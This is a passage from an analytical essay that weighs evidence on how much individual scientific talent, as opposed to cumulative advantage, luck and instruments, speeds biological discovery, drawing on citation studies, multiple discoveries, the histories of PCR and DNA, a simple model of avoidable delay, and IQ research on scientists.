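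Ibrahim and Zaki, who studied GitHub, also avoid calling the lasting factor ability. Earlier research had found that the chance of programmers on the site accepting a contribution varies with the contributor's apparent gender and country. These traits rarely change, so any advantage they bring would look like stable talent.

They also compared the same programmers before and after the release of ChatGPT. The lasting factor became slightly more important, but by about as much as it had for an earlier group as they grew older. The main comparison included only 421 programmers, so the result is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of AI tools in either direction.

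### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known description of cumulative advantage in 1968. He called it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have much receiving more. He argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for equally good work, in addition to attracting money and staff.

Merton illustrated the role of chance with the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. Whoever comes 41st may be just as good as the person in the last seat but gets none of the prestige. The ideal test would compare what happens to the two afterward, and two studies have come close, one looking at credit and the other at money.

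Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied 424 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. An appointment brings a large budget as well as prestige, so the researchers looked only at papers published before it, which the money could not have improved. They found good matches for 3,636 of these papers among those by scientists who had won smaller early-career prizes. The papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors and had been cited at nearly the same rate.

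If prestige brings extra credit, the new investigators' old papers should have been cited more after the appointment than similar papers by the other scientists. They were, but only slightly, and the gain faded. Papers at least two years old at the appointment showed no clear gain. Papers from the year before it gained about three extra citations in the first year and 24 over ten years, compared with 68 in total for the similar papers. The gain was larger for younger investigators, unusual topics and less prestigious journals, which suggests that readers rely on reputation mainly when they can't easily judge the work.

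This is fairly good evidence that fame alone does not create scientific stars. Nintil reads it similarly, and adds that citations per paper fell by around 11% after scientists won a Nobel Prize, before recovering. Laureates also moved into new topics around the same time, which may explain the dip. But Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists who were all already successful, and someone unknown might gain more from a prize. They also deliberately left out the effects of money, which they consider the main way advantages accumulate.

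*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied funding directly, using the €250,000 grants that the Dutch research council offers to recent PhD graduates. Reviewers score the applicants, and the council funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same scores, so which side they land on is close to random.

Not counting the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money over the next eight years as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Among the winners, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant and 28% became full professors, compared with 10% and 19% of the losers.

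Part of the gap arose because fewer losers applied for the mid-career grant, 40% compared with 59% of the winners. Among applicants, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% would have won the grant. Discouragement therefore explains perhaps a third of the gap. The winners' higher success rate could come from the prestige of the first grant, or from having more time to write a good proposal.

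Nintil doubts that the two groups were alike, because they seemed to differ considerably in citations and publications. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in applicants' earlier records at the cut-off. If ability explained the later funding, the chance of a mid-career grant should have risen steadily with rank, but the only clear jump between neighboring groups was at the cut-off. The advantage looks real, though it may be larger in the Netherlands than elsewhere because this program is young scientists' main source of money there.

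Despite the extra money, winners at the cut-off did not differ clearly from losers in later publications or citations. Perhaps the losers found other funding, or the winners used the money for work that citation counts miss. Still, luck with a first grant affected people's funding and jobs much more than it affected their citations.

### How much room this leaves for skill

Fame and early funding are unlikely to explain most of the personal factor. A Howard Hughes appointment raised citations by only about a third over ten years, even for the papers that gained most, while the top 1% of physicists by Q get nearly three times as many citations per paper as a typical physicist.

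Other advantages are harder to rule out. A scientist who trains with a Nobel laureate, joins a rich university at 30 and stays there has an advantage from the first paper onward. That advantage would raise Q by a constant amount, as would working in a crowded field, where papers collect more citations. Neither Azoulay's method nor Bol's would detect either effect.

Skill is probably a large part of the personal factor, but we can't tell from these studies whether it is a third or most of it. The difference matters a great deal for Amodei's argument. In the worked example, the favored thousand are about 43 times as likely to succeed as everyone else. Suppose skill and position contribute equally and their effects multiply, so each raises the chance of success about 6.5-fold. Newcomers with the skill but an ordinary position would then have about a 4.6% chance per try. With two tries each,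 a thousand of them would make about 92 breakthroughs, compared with 600 if skill explained the whole 43-fold difference and 14 if it explained none of it.

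## Simultaneous and late discoveries

Career statistics can show that some scientists consistently outperform others, but not what biology would have lost without them. The best evidence of that loss comes from comparing dates, which shows how close the nearest rival was and how long a discovery had been feasible before someone made it. The history of science includes many close rivals and long delays.

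### The case that discoveries are inevitable

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas took these multiple discoveries as a sign that discoveries become more or less inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist.

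Robert Merton, who named the Matthew effect, claimed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He meant that others would have made even the discoveries that have only one known discoverer. This is hard to refute, because rivals may have stopped work when they read the first published paper. Unpublished results are a fairer test, because rivals couldn't have read them. The English physicist Henry Cavendish kept many of his results to himself, and other people later found the same things. But even an inevitable discovery can be delayed by decades. Coulomb published the law of force between electric charges about 12 years after Cavendish had measured it, and Ohm published his law of electric current 46 years after Cavendish had found it.

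Merton still thought genius mattered. He went through about 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and found 32 discoveries that other scientists had also made, with 30 people between them matching those 32. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) therefore describes a genius as the "functional equivalent" of a considerable number of less talented scientists. On this view, great scientists take part in many multiples and affect the speed of science more than its direction. An extra Kelvin would be very valuable, but a funder could in principle get the same discoveries by hiring enough other physicists. The comparison somewhat overstates Kelvin's advantage, since several of the 30 were also great scientists and made discoveries that he didn't.

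Merton also warned that discoveries are inevitable only if enough people are trying to make them. Historians know who succeeded, but rarely how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He thought that if funders supported only one group per problem to avoid duplication, some discoveries might not happen for a long time. Duplication also makes a result harder to overlook.

Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 6 had five. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared such lists with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that every possible discovery has the same expected number of discoverers, μ. The number of discoveries with k + 1 discoverers, divided by the number with k, should then equal μ/(k + 1). Comparing Merton's cases with three discoverers to those with two gives a μ of about 0.9. Comparing four with three gives 1.3, and five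 with four gives 1.8. Since μ rises when it should stay constant, some discoveries probably attracted many more searchers than others.

### Counting multiples with citations

Such lists depend on which cases historians happened to notice. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, instead searched for multiples in a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, D, which sorts later papers into three groups:

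D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of papers that cite the article but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. If these are 80, 10 and 30, D is 70/120, or 0.58. A high D suggests that researchers no longer needed the older work. Li and colleagues argue that such an article has displaced its most-cited reference, much as light bulbs displaced candles. As a check, they found that high-D papers shared a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% if fields were chosen at random.

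Li and colleagues then took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and looked for groups that had displaced the same reference. Most groups were small and a few were very large. The same pattern appeared in Merton's list, a longer list by Simonton, and data on protein structures. It contradicts the Poisson model, but Li and colleagues think it supports Merton's main claim that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions.

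Their conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. A few very large groups show that some problems had many solvers, but not that most breakthroughs had a second discoverer. If the 624 multiples they counted averaged three papers each, they would account for only about 15% of the 12,564 papers. Two papers can also displace the same reference without making the same discovery, or can displace it decades apart. For example, they credit the structure of DNA independently to James Watson and Francis Crick and to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data, and only they worked out how DNA's bases pair.

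The index probably misses some real multiples too. If one of two rival papers cites the other, later papers that cite both lower the citing paper's D. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Kim, Kojaku and Ahn consider the index unreliable for finding multiples. Their newer measure, presented in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2026), also takes indirect citation links into account and picks out both Nobel-winning papers and simultaneous discoveries. Better detection should help, but finding multiples reliably is not enough to determine the share of breakthroughs that would have happened anyway.

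### Whether DNA's structure needed Watson and Crick

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements helped Watson and Crick find the double helix in 1953, thought others could soon have found it too. He wrote that, with few exceptions, "it is science that makes the men". The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent disagreed in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972).

Stent knew most of the people who had been working on the structure of DNA. He accepted that others would have found it, but thought they would have worked it out in pieces over many months or years. One researcher might have seen that DNA has two strands, another that hydrogen bonds join them, and a third that adenine pairs with thymine and guanine with cytosine. Someone would eventually have noticed that the pairing explains how DNA copies itself. Other researchers would have published wrong structures along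 the way, as the chemist Linus Pauling had already done.

Stent argued more broadly that scientific discoveries are as personal as works of art. A critic in The Spectator (1973) objected that he blurred the content of a discovery with how it was made. The content matters more for the returns to talent, and on that point Stent conceded most of Chargaff's case. Crick considered the path to the double helix "fairly commonplace". Franklin's notebooks suggest that the structure might have been found fairly soon without Watson and Crick, because by late February 1953 she had concluded that DNA had two strands, though she had not yet worked out how the bases pair. A delay of a year or two seems a reasonable guess. Even that would have been a serious loss, given how much other work depended on the structure.

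### How often a rival is close behind

Independent discovery is less common than famous cases suggest. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* estimates that about 2 to 3% of ordinary papers report a result that someone else found independently. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists, and 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects would be scooped before they were finished. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6% of new technical terms first appeared in two or more papers in the same year, though some of those papers may have had the same author.

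Clancy also calculates that if someone else has a 2 to 3% chance each year of making a missed discovery, the chance that nobody has made it after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. With a 10% yearly chance, that falls to 12%. He thinks important ideas may be closer to the 10% case, as long as people can tell in advance that they are important.

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, built a program to find twin papers in biomedicine. It looks for pairs that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, which suggests that the two share credit for one discovery. It found 10,927 pairs among the 29 million papers in PubMed, a biomedical database. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, he offers four ways to check how alike two papers are, including comparing their wording and counting the months between them. This collection is far larger than Ogburn and Thomas's, but it can't show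 how common twins are, because the program needs papers with several citations and accessible text, and misses races in which the winner took nearly all the credit.

The Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, offers a more complete record. Journals require teams to deposit a structure before publishing it, and the archive keeps the data secret until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) could therefore identify races, in which two teams determined the structure of the same or a very similar protein without access to each other's data. They counted a race whenever the losing team deposited its structure before the winner's became public. They found 1,611 races from 1999 to 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

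In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data on an enzyme complex seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team and released it two months before Leiden's came out. The two structures were nearly identical, so without the Irvine team biologists would have waited two more months for the structure. Most of the other races were probably about as close, because teams usually publish two to six months after depositing.

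Losing a race to a discovery reduced citations less than scientists expected. Papers from losing teams received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, or about 44% of the pair's total, and were only about 3% less likely to be published. Structural biologists who answered a survey expected to lose 59% of their citations.

The stronger team did not reliably win. About 28% of winners and 22% of losers came from top-50 universities, and the winners' backgrounds predicted only about 6% more citations than the losers' did. Winning a close race is therefore weak evidence of greater ability, even though the winner gets most of the credit.

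The 5% figure excludes rivals who were further behind or had abandoned the work. It also covers all structures, while the contested ones tended to be more important, averaging 26 citations in five years versus 17 for the rest. Stein (2021) found that structures with more potential attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster but did poorer work. Kellogg Insight (2025) puts the time saved on the most competitive proteins at two months. If this is typical, adding researchers to problems already considered important saves little time, and some of the saving comes from rushing.

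### The polymerase chain reaction

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, is probably a better example of a late breakthrough than CRISPR. A researcher heats the DNA to separate its strands, then cools it so that two short synthetic pieces of DNA, called primers, attach at either end of the target. A polymerase enzyme extends each primer into a full copy. Every cycle can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion (2³⁰).

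In 1971 Kjell Kleppe and his colleagues in Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory described copying DNA with two primers and suggested repeating the cycle with fresh enzyme each time. Khorana had won a Nobel Prize three years earlier, so the laboratory had talent as well as the idea. But the laboratory did not develop the method, and other biologists forgot about it.

Kary Mullis thought of PCR independently in 1983 while working at Cetus, a California biotechnology company, where he made short pieces of DNA for other researchers. Most of his colleagues were unimpressed at first. A Cetus team that included Randall Saiki and Henry Erlich got the method working reliably and published it in December 1985 as part of a test for sickle cell disease. Heating destroyed the enzyme in every cycle, so the team later switched to one from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. The chemical company DuPont argued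 in court that the 1971 paper made Cetus's patents invalid, but the jury sided with Cetus. Mullis won a Nobel Prize in 1993.

Probably only about four of the twelve years between 1971 and 1983 were avoidable delay. In 1971 primers took a specialist laboratory months to make, and biologists needed to know the DNA sequence at both ends of a gene to design them. Sanger's and Gilbert's sequencing methods appeared in 1977, and primers became much easier to make over the next few years. Researchers had purified the heat-resistant enzyme in 1976, so it was not the obstacle. PCR was probably practical by about 1979.

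Those four years are good evidence for Amodei's view that scientists miss feasible discoveries. Thousands of biologists could have used PCR, and no rival is known to have been close behind Mullis. It is less clear that they missed it for lack of intelligence. Many distinguished molecular biologists missed the idea, and Mullis made no other discovery of comparable importance. He had plenty of primers and time to think about new uses for them, which may have mattered as much as his ability.

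### Papers that readers ignored for decades

Some papers report discoveries that other scientists take a long time to use. In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studied citation patterns, called these papers sleeping beauties. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues looked for them among 22 million papers. They drew a straight line on each paper's citation graph from its year of publication to its peak year, and measured how far its citations fell below the line. They found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that long delays were less exceptional than researchers had thought.

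A late rise in citations does not show that earlier readers were at fault. One paper in the study, published in 1958, described a way to make graphite oxide. Even a brilliant reader in 1965 might have had little use for the method. The paper attracted much more attention about fifty years after it was published, after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that chemists could make from graphite oxide.

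Stent proposed a test that separates this kind of delay from neglect. He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects it to what scientists already accept. His main example was the 1944 experiment in which Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Geneticists discussed the result but did little with it. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave it more than a passing mention. Stent admitted he had missed its importance too.

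He blamed the chemistry of the time. Many biologists thought DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, in which case it could not store information. By 1950 Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the units varied between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a virus injects mostly DNA into the bacteria it infects, and opinion changed almost immediately.

Chargaff turned his laboratory to DNA because he read Avery's 1944 paper, and within six years he had helped to correct chemists' account of the molecule. If Stent is right, cleverer readers in 1944 could not have done much with Avery's result until somebody made that correction, but several capable readers might have made it sooner. Prematurity explains some of the delay, but the length of the delay can still depend on how many people take an odd result seriously.

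### Discoveries that had to wait for instruments

The opposing view is that discoveries usually follow once the right instrument exists. In *Progress In The Biological Sciences*, a 1996 letter to *The Scientist*, Friedberg argued that biology's advances depend on tools. He wrote that Watson and Crick would not have found the double helix without X-ray film. In 2024 Alexander Krauss examined every Nobel-winning discovery in science and many other major ones, and concluded that all had required sophisticated methods or instruments.

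The dates of some biological discoveries fit this view well. Franklin and Gosling took their clearest X-ray picture of DNA in May 1952, and Watson and Crick worked out the structure within ten months. Hamilton Smith described an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence in 1970, and Paul Berg's group joined DNA from two sources in 1972. Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed in 1838 and 1839 that plants and animals are made of cells, about a decade after lens makers had greatly improved the microscope.

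However, a discovery that requires an instrument can still come long after it. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s, but most doctors did not accept that microbes cause disease until about two centuries later. The wait for better microscopes and ways of growing bacteria explains part of that delay, though surely not all of it. Krauss's finding shows that talent needs tools, which few people would dispute, but Amodei's argument depends on how long the delay lasts after the tools arrive.

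### A model of avoidable delay

A simple model can account for both rivals and long delays. Suppose a discovery has become feasible, N people are able to make it, and each has a small chance h of doing so in any year. Their combined chance is about Nh a year, so the expected wait is

avoidable delay ≈ 1/(Nh)

Five searchers with a 1% chance each would take about 20 years on average. Fifty would take about two.

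If nobody stopped after the first success, the expected gap between the first and second discoveries would also be about 1/(Nh). When many people are searching, the gap is only months and historians record a multiple discovery, but when few are searching, it lasts years and the first discoverer looks irreplaceable. With different values of N, the model can therefore fit both the near-simultaneous CRISPR papers of 2012 and the forgotten idea behind PCR.

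The gap between rivals also gives a rough estimate of the avoidable delay. If the runner-up was three months behind, the discovery had probably been feasible for months rather than decades. A single gap is weak evidence, because it depends heavily on luck and rivals often start after reading the same paper.

Adding searchers shortens only the avoidable part of the wait. If a discovery needs 15 years of work on its prerequisites and then goes unmade for another 20, ten times as many searchers would cut the 20 years to 2, and the total from 35 to 17. The table repeats this calculation for CRISPR and PCR, using rough estimates of avoidable delay from their histories.

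| Discovery | Prerequisites (years) | Avoidable delay (years) | Total | Total with ten times the searchers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 10-fold |
| Prerequisites missing | 15 | 20 | 35 | 17 | 2.1-fold |
| PCR, 1971–83 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8.4 | 1.4-fold |
| CRISPR editing, 1987–2013 | 21 | 5 | 26 | 21.5 | 1.2-fold |

Returns also fall quickly. In the 35-year example, the first tenfold increase in searchers saves 18 years. Another tenfold increase saves less than two.

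More talent might also have produced the prerequisites sooner, including the virus sequences that Mojica needed. Suppose that 9 of the 15 years were avoidable and the other 6 were spent building instruments and running experiments. Ten times as many searchers at every stage would then cut 35 years to about 9, nearly a fourfold speed-up. That makes the figures for PCR and CRISPR look too pessimistic. But the speed-up would reach fivefold only if unavoidable work took up no more than about 11% of the original time, and tenfold only if there were no unavoidable work.

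In this model, the benefit of adding researchers also depends on which problem they join. Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance per year of solving the problem they work on, with 91 on one popular problem and one on each of nine neglected problems. The popular problem takes about 1.1 years on average, and each neglected one takes 100. Another 90 people would save about half a year on the popular problem, but if they were split evenly among the neglected problems, they would cut the average wait for each from 100 years to about nine.

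In practice, nobody knows which neglected problems will turn out to matter. Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterward, since few people look for them. The CRISPR repeats were an example in the 1990s. A policy of spreading researchers widely would fund much work that leads nowhere, and the model does not include that cost.

It also assumes that searchers succeed or fail independently. If they all trained the same way and share the same mistaken belief, as geneticists did about DNA in 1944, ten times as many of them may still miss the same discovery. A smaller number of people from other fields could then help more.

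### What researchers would have to measure

Applying the model to all of biology would require an impartial list of breakthroughs, which prizes do not provide. For each breakthrough, specialists would have to determine when the last prerequisite became available, ideally before learning the date of the discovery, to avoid hindsight bias. Researchers would also need to know who else was attempting each discovery. Publications omit most failed attempts, but grant applications and laboratory notebooks would reveal some of them, and archives like the Protein Data Bank record finished work that never reached a journal.

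The hardest quantity to measure is h. Merton's account of Kelvin implies that one exceptional scientist can do the work of many ordinary ones. If so, adding a few exceptional scientists would shorten delays as much as adding many ordinary ones. Dates alone cannot confirm this because they depend on both N and h. A short delay could result from a few brilliant searchers or many competent ones.

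## Tests of scientists' intelligence and skill

Some researchers may be far more likely than others to make a discovery, and psychologists have studied whether intelligence explains this. Most have used IQ tests, which combine several kinds of reasoning problem and are scaled so that the average score is 100 and about 2% of people score above 130. Amodei's definition of intelligence also includes creativity and planning, so a weak link between IQ and discovery would not refute his argument, but a strong link would strongly support it.

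### Roe's eminent scientists

Anne Roe, an American psychologist, carried out the best-known study around 1950. She tested 64 eminent men, of whom 20 were biologists, 22 were physicists and 22 were psychologists or anthropologists. She found most of them through the membership lists of scientific societies and the opinions of specialists in each field. The men she tested included the geneticists George Beadle and Hermann Muller, who both won Nobel Prizes.

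Ordinary IQ tests were too easy for such scientists, so Roe obtained harder verbal, spatial and mathematical problems from the Educational Testing Service, which ran the SAT, a college entrance exam. To convert the results into IQs, she gave the same problems to doctoral students at Teachers College in New York, who also took a standard IQ test.

The median scientist had an IQ equivalent of 166 on the verbal test, 137 on the spatial test and 154 on the mathematical one. *Intelligence and Religious and Political Differences* (Dutton and Lynn, 2014) lists typical scores for each field.

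| Field | Verbal | Spatial | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 162 | 137 | 165 |
| Theoretical physicists | 168 | 149 | Test too easy |
| Experimental physicists | 154 | 141 | Test too easy |
| Psychologists | 163 | 141 | 162 |
| Anthropologists | 165 | 135 | 142 |

The biologists scored about as well as the psychologists and somewhat below the theoretical physicists. Age may explain part of the biologists' lower spatial scores, because older scientists did worse on that test and the physicists were the youngest group.

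*IQ, Creativity and the Twisted Pear* (Towers 1988), an essay for a Mensa newsletter, reports that only six of Roe's 64 eminent scientists scored below 148 on the verbal test. Psychologists have often supposed that intelligence stops mattering for creative work above an IQ of about 120, far below that score. If so, eminent scientists should score no higher than ordinary ones.

But Roe's IQ equivalents are too high to take literally. Two geneticists and a psychologist solved 27 of the 30 mathematical problems, which her conversion equates to an IQ of 194. On a bell curve, about one person in five billion would score that high, and the world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950. Roe found three among the 40 or so men who took the test. She had extended a scale based on education students far beyond the range where she could check it against any standard test.

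The students were also the wrong comparison group. To learn what distinguishes great biologists, Roe would have needed to give the same problems to ordinary biologists of similar age.

### Ordinary scientists

The closest substitute is a study from the University of Cambridge, where the geneticist John Gibson gave a standard IQ test in the 1960s to men under 35 who held posts in the science departments. *Biological Aspects of a High Socio-Economic Group* (Gibson, 1970) reports a mean of 126.5 and a range from 110 to 141. About 15% scored below 118, roughly the pass mark for the exam that selected English children for academic secondary schools. Two had failed that exam as children.

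Gibson and Phyllis Light had earlier found average IQs of 126.1 for biologists, 127.7 for physicists, and 130.0 for a combined group of mathematicians, chemists and biochemists. Dutton and Lynn calculated a similar average, about 123, from school tests of 6,259 Americans who earned doctorates in 1958.

Roe's biologists scored an average of about 28 points higher across her three tests than the Cambridge biologists did on theirs. Much of that gap must come from differences between the tests, but nobody knows how much. If even ten points were real, eminent biologists would be noticeably more intelligent than ordinary ones. Dutton and Lynn consider the Cambridge scores more reliable because everyone there took the same standard test.

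Gibson also tested 52 of the scientists' brothers, who averaged 121.7. The difference of about five points is small compared with the standard deviation of the brothers' scores, which was 10.5. Other traits, or luck, probably strongly influenced which brother came to work in a Cambridge laboratory.

Alan Bayer and John Folger reported in 1966 that American biochemists' IQs had little or no relationship to how often other scientists cited them. This is the most relevant result for biology, and it counts against Amodei's view. Gibson and Light reached a similar conclusion. The psychologist R. E. Rawles, in a letter to *Times Higher Education* about Dutton and Lynn's use of the Cambridge data, quoted Gibson and Light's view that IQ "seems not to be related to success as a scientist" above a threshold that varies by field. But everyone in the Cambridge sample had already succeeded well enough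 to get a post there. The sample was also small. Rawles counted 131 men, only ten of whom were social scientists.

### Why a real effect can look small

Range restriction makes correlations between IQ and success among working scientists hard to interpret. Universities have already excluded most people with low scores, so the remaining scientists differ little in IQ, and other differences account for more of the variation in their success.

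Suppose that IQ and scientific achievement would have a correlation of ρ if everyone in the population became a scientist. In a selected group whose IQ scores have only u times the normal spread, the correlation r is

r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

The standard deviation of IQ is 15 in the general population and was 6.3 among Gibson's scientists, so u is 0.42. If ρ is 0.5, r is 0.24. IQ would explain 25% of the variation in achievement across the population but less than 6% among the scientists, even though each extra IQ point would add as much to a scientist's expected achievement as to anyone else's.

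Citations weaken the correlation further because they measure achievement imperfectly. If they correlate at 0.6 with real achievement, the correlation falls from 0.24 to 0.14, and a study would need about 400 scientists to detect it reliably. Hiring may also hide some of the effect. A man with an IQ of 112 who won a post at Cambridge probably had some other unusual strength, so the low scorers who were hired would perform better than their IQs alone would suggest.

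People of extreme ability can also have a large advantage even when the correlation is small. The table shows the estimated chance that a scientist ranks in the top 1% of a group like Gibson's, assuming that achievement follows a bell curve and rises with IQ at a constant rate.

| Correlation among scientists | Correlation in the whole population | Chance of reaching the top 1% with an IQ of 126.5 | Chance with an IQ of 160 |
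|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.8% | 13% |

A correlation of 0.10, which many researchers would dismiss as trivial, would make the scientist with an IQ of 160 more than three times as likely to reach the top 1%. That figure assumes that the benefit of a higher IQ continues well past 141, the highest score at Cambridge. If the benefit levels off at 130, the figures in the last column are far too high. The best evidence on whether it levels off therefore comes from people with extremely high scores.

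### People with exceptional scores

In the 1920s, the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began following 1,528 gifted children with an average IQ of 151. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* (2018), an extract from a book by Dean Keith Simonton, reports that none of them won a Nobel Prize. The physicists Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who had scored too low as boys to join the study, each won one. Shockley later studied scientists' productivity, and Alvarez became one of Roe's 64 scientists.

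The two boys show that a single childhood test can miss exceptional scientists. The lack of laureates among Terman's children is much weaker evidence of this, because Nobel Prizes are rare. If one person in a million wins a science Nobel, and Terman's children were a hundred times as likely to win as everyone else, the expected number of winners among them would be only 0.15.

Simonton also reports that the most successful men in the group had about the same IQs as the least successful. This is better evidence against a strong effect, but range restriction applies here too. A test designed for ordinary schoolchildren also may not have distinguished well among the very brightest.

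The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, used a harder test. Children took the SAT by age 13, several years earlier than usual, and psychologists followed those who scored in the top 1% for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning. The highest-scoring quarter of this group went on to earn more doctorates and patents than the lowest-scoring quarter. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues also found differences in patents and scientific publications among people with the same level of degree, so extra education does not explain the whole advantage.

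This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120 or 130, because everyone in the study was already above it. However, the patents cover all kinds of technology, and patents are far more common than breakthroughs in biology. Interests also mattered. For 677 members of the study, a questionnaire about values improved predictions of which kind of degree they would earn, even after the psychologists took SAT scores into account.

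Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and their colleagues matched patents with the intelligence test scores of Finnish men, who took the test during military service. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors. The relationship persisted when the economists compared brothers close in age, which removes most of the influence of family income and education. Test scores also mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer. But the study counted anyone with a patent in any industry as an inventor, so it provides little evidence about who invents biology's main tools.

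Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied an even more selective group, contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the world's best teenage mathematicians try to solve six problems over two days. Those with higher scores later published more mathematics and received more citations. Differences in ability therefore seem to matter even among people who are exceptionally good at mathematics. Contestants from poorer countries produced less research than contestants with the same scores from richer countries, which suggests that talented people achieve less when they have fewer opportunities.

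It is doubtful how far the Olympiad result applies to biology. The contest tests something close to a mathematician's work, which requires little equipment and no waiting for cells to grow. *Are assessments of scientific intelligence biased toward mathematically oriented fields*, an opinion column in Scientific American, argues that child prodigies are much more common in mathematics and physics than in other fields, and that most accomplished scientists were not prodigies. The columnist knew of only one true prodigy in chemistry, Robert Woodward.

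These studies make it likely that more intelligence helps at every level, including among scientists, but they do not show how much it helps in biology. The one study of biochemists found almost no effect. Range restriction could have hidden a useful effect, but that possibility is not evidence that one exists.

### Other parts of research skill

Tests consist of problems that someone else has chosen and knows to be solvable, whereas scientists have to find their own. Mojica's most valuable decision was to spend a decade on DNA repeats that almost everyone else ignored. Reasoning ability may help scientists recognize such opportunities, but so may curiosity, a willingness to work on unfashionable topics, or a job at a university with little money for other research.

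Knowledge of several fields can matter as much as depth in one, and Boyden's engineering background probably helped him. More intelligent people may learn a second field faster, but they still have to decide to learn it, and most biologists are rewarded for staying in one field.

Catharine Cox, a student of Terman's, produced the classic evidence on persistence in 1926. She and other raters estimated the childhood IQs of 301 famous historical figures from their biographies. The estimates correlated only moderately with fame. For the 100 people with the best records, the raters also scored 67 personality traits, and persistence stood out. Cox concluded that people with high intelligence and extraordinary persistence achieve more than people with extraordinary intelligence and somewhat less persistence.

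Cox's method probably exaggerates the importance of persistence. Biographers like to describe famous people as determined, and the raters knew what each person had gone on to achieve. Someone who worked stubbornly for thirty years on an idea that failed would seldom have a biography. Simonton adds that Cox's IQ estimates often relied on specialized skills, such as early musical composition, that ordinary IQ tests do not measure.

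Roe reached a similar view from long interviews with living scientists. She thought the trait they shared most clearly was absorption in their work. Most of them worked long hours and preferred work to other activities. Her study had the same problem as Cox's, because she did not interview equally absorbed scientists who had achieved little.

Experimental skill may be the hardest part of a scientist's ability to test on paper. Sanger rated himself better at experiments than at thinking, and no IQ test would measure whether someone can get a difficult reaction to work. Psychologists could learn more by having many scientists do the same experiment.

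### Many scientists, one reaction

Researchers at Newcastle University came close to doing this with a computer game based on PCR, a method of copying DNA, which Fellermann, Shirt‐Ediss and colleagues (2019) describe in *Design of experiments and the virtual PCR simulator*. Players try to make as much pure DNA as possible in as little time as possible. They choose 12 settings, including the temperature and length of each step, the amounts of the ingredients and the type of enzyme. The program then simulates the reaction, adds random errors like those of a real pipette, and shows the result within seconds.

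More than 60 scientists played the game in one study, and their strategies differed widely. Some never changed their initial amounts of primer and DNA building blocks. Others varied one and then the other, and some changed both at once, so they could not tell which change had caused the result. Some made small changes to their first guess, while others jumped to very different settings after a bad result.

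Lendrem (2025) writes in *R&D by Design* that some scientists found a reasonable solution quickly, while others ran many experiments and never found one. Most searched near their starting point. Fellermann and colleagues also found that even large groups of very experienced scientists in their classes left much of the range unexplored. One player never changed the temperature for two of the three steps during a 40-minute session.

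Many players changed one setting at a time, a method schools often teach. This can fail when the effect of one setting depends on another. Suppose a reaction yields 40 units of DNA. Raising the temperature alone reduces the yield to 30, and lengthening a step alone reduces it to 35, but doing both raises it to 80. A scientist who tests each change separately will return to the original settings, more confident in them. Testing all four combinations would show that making both changes works best.

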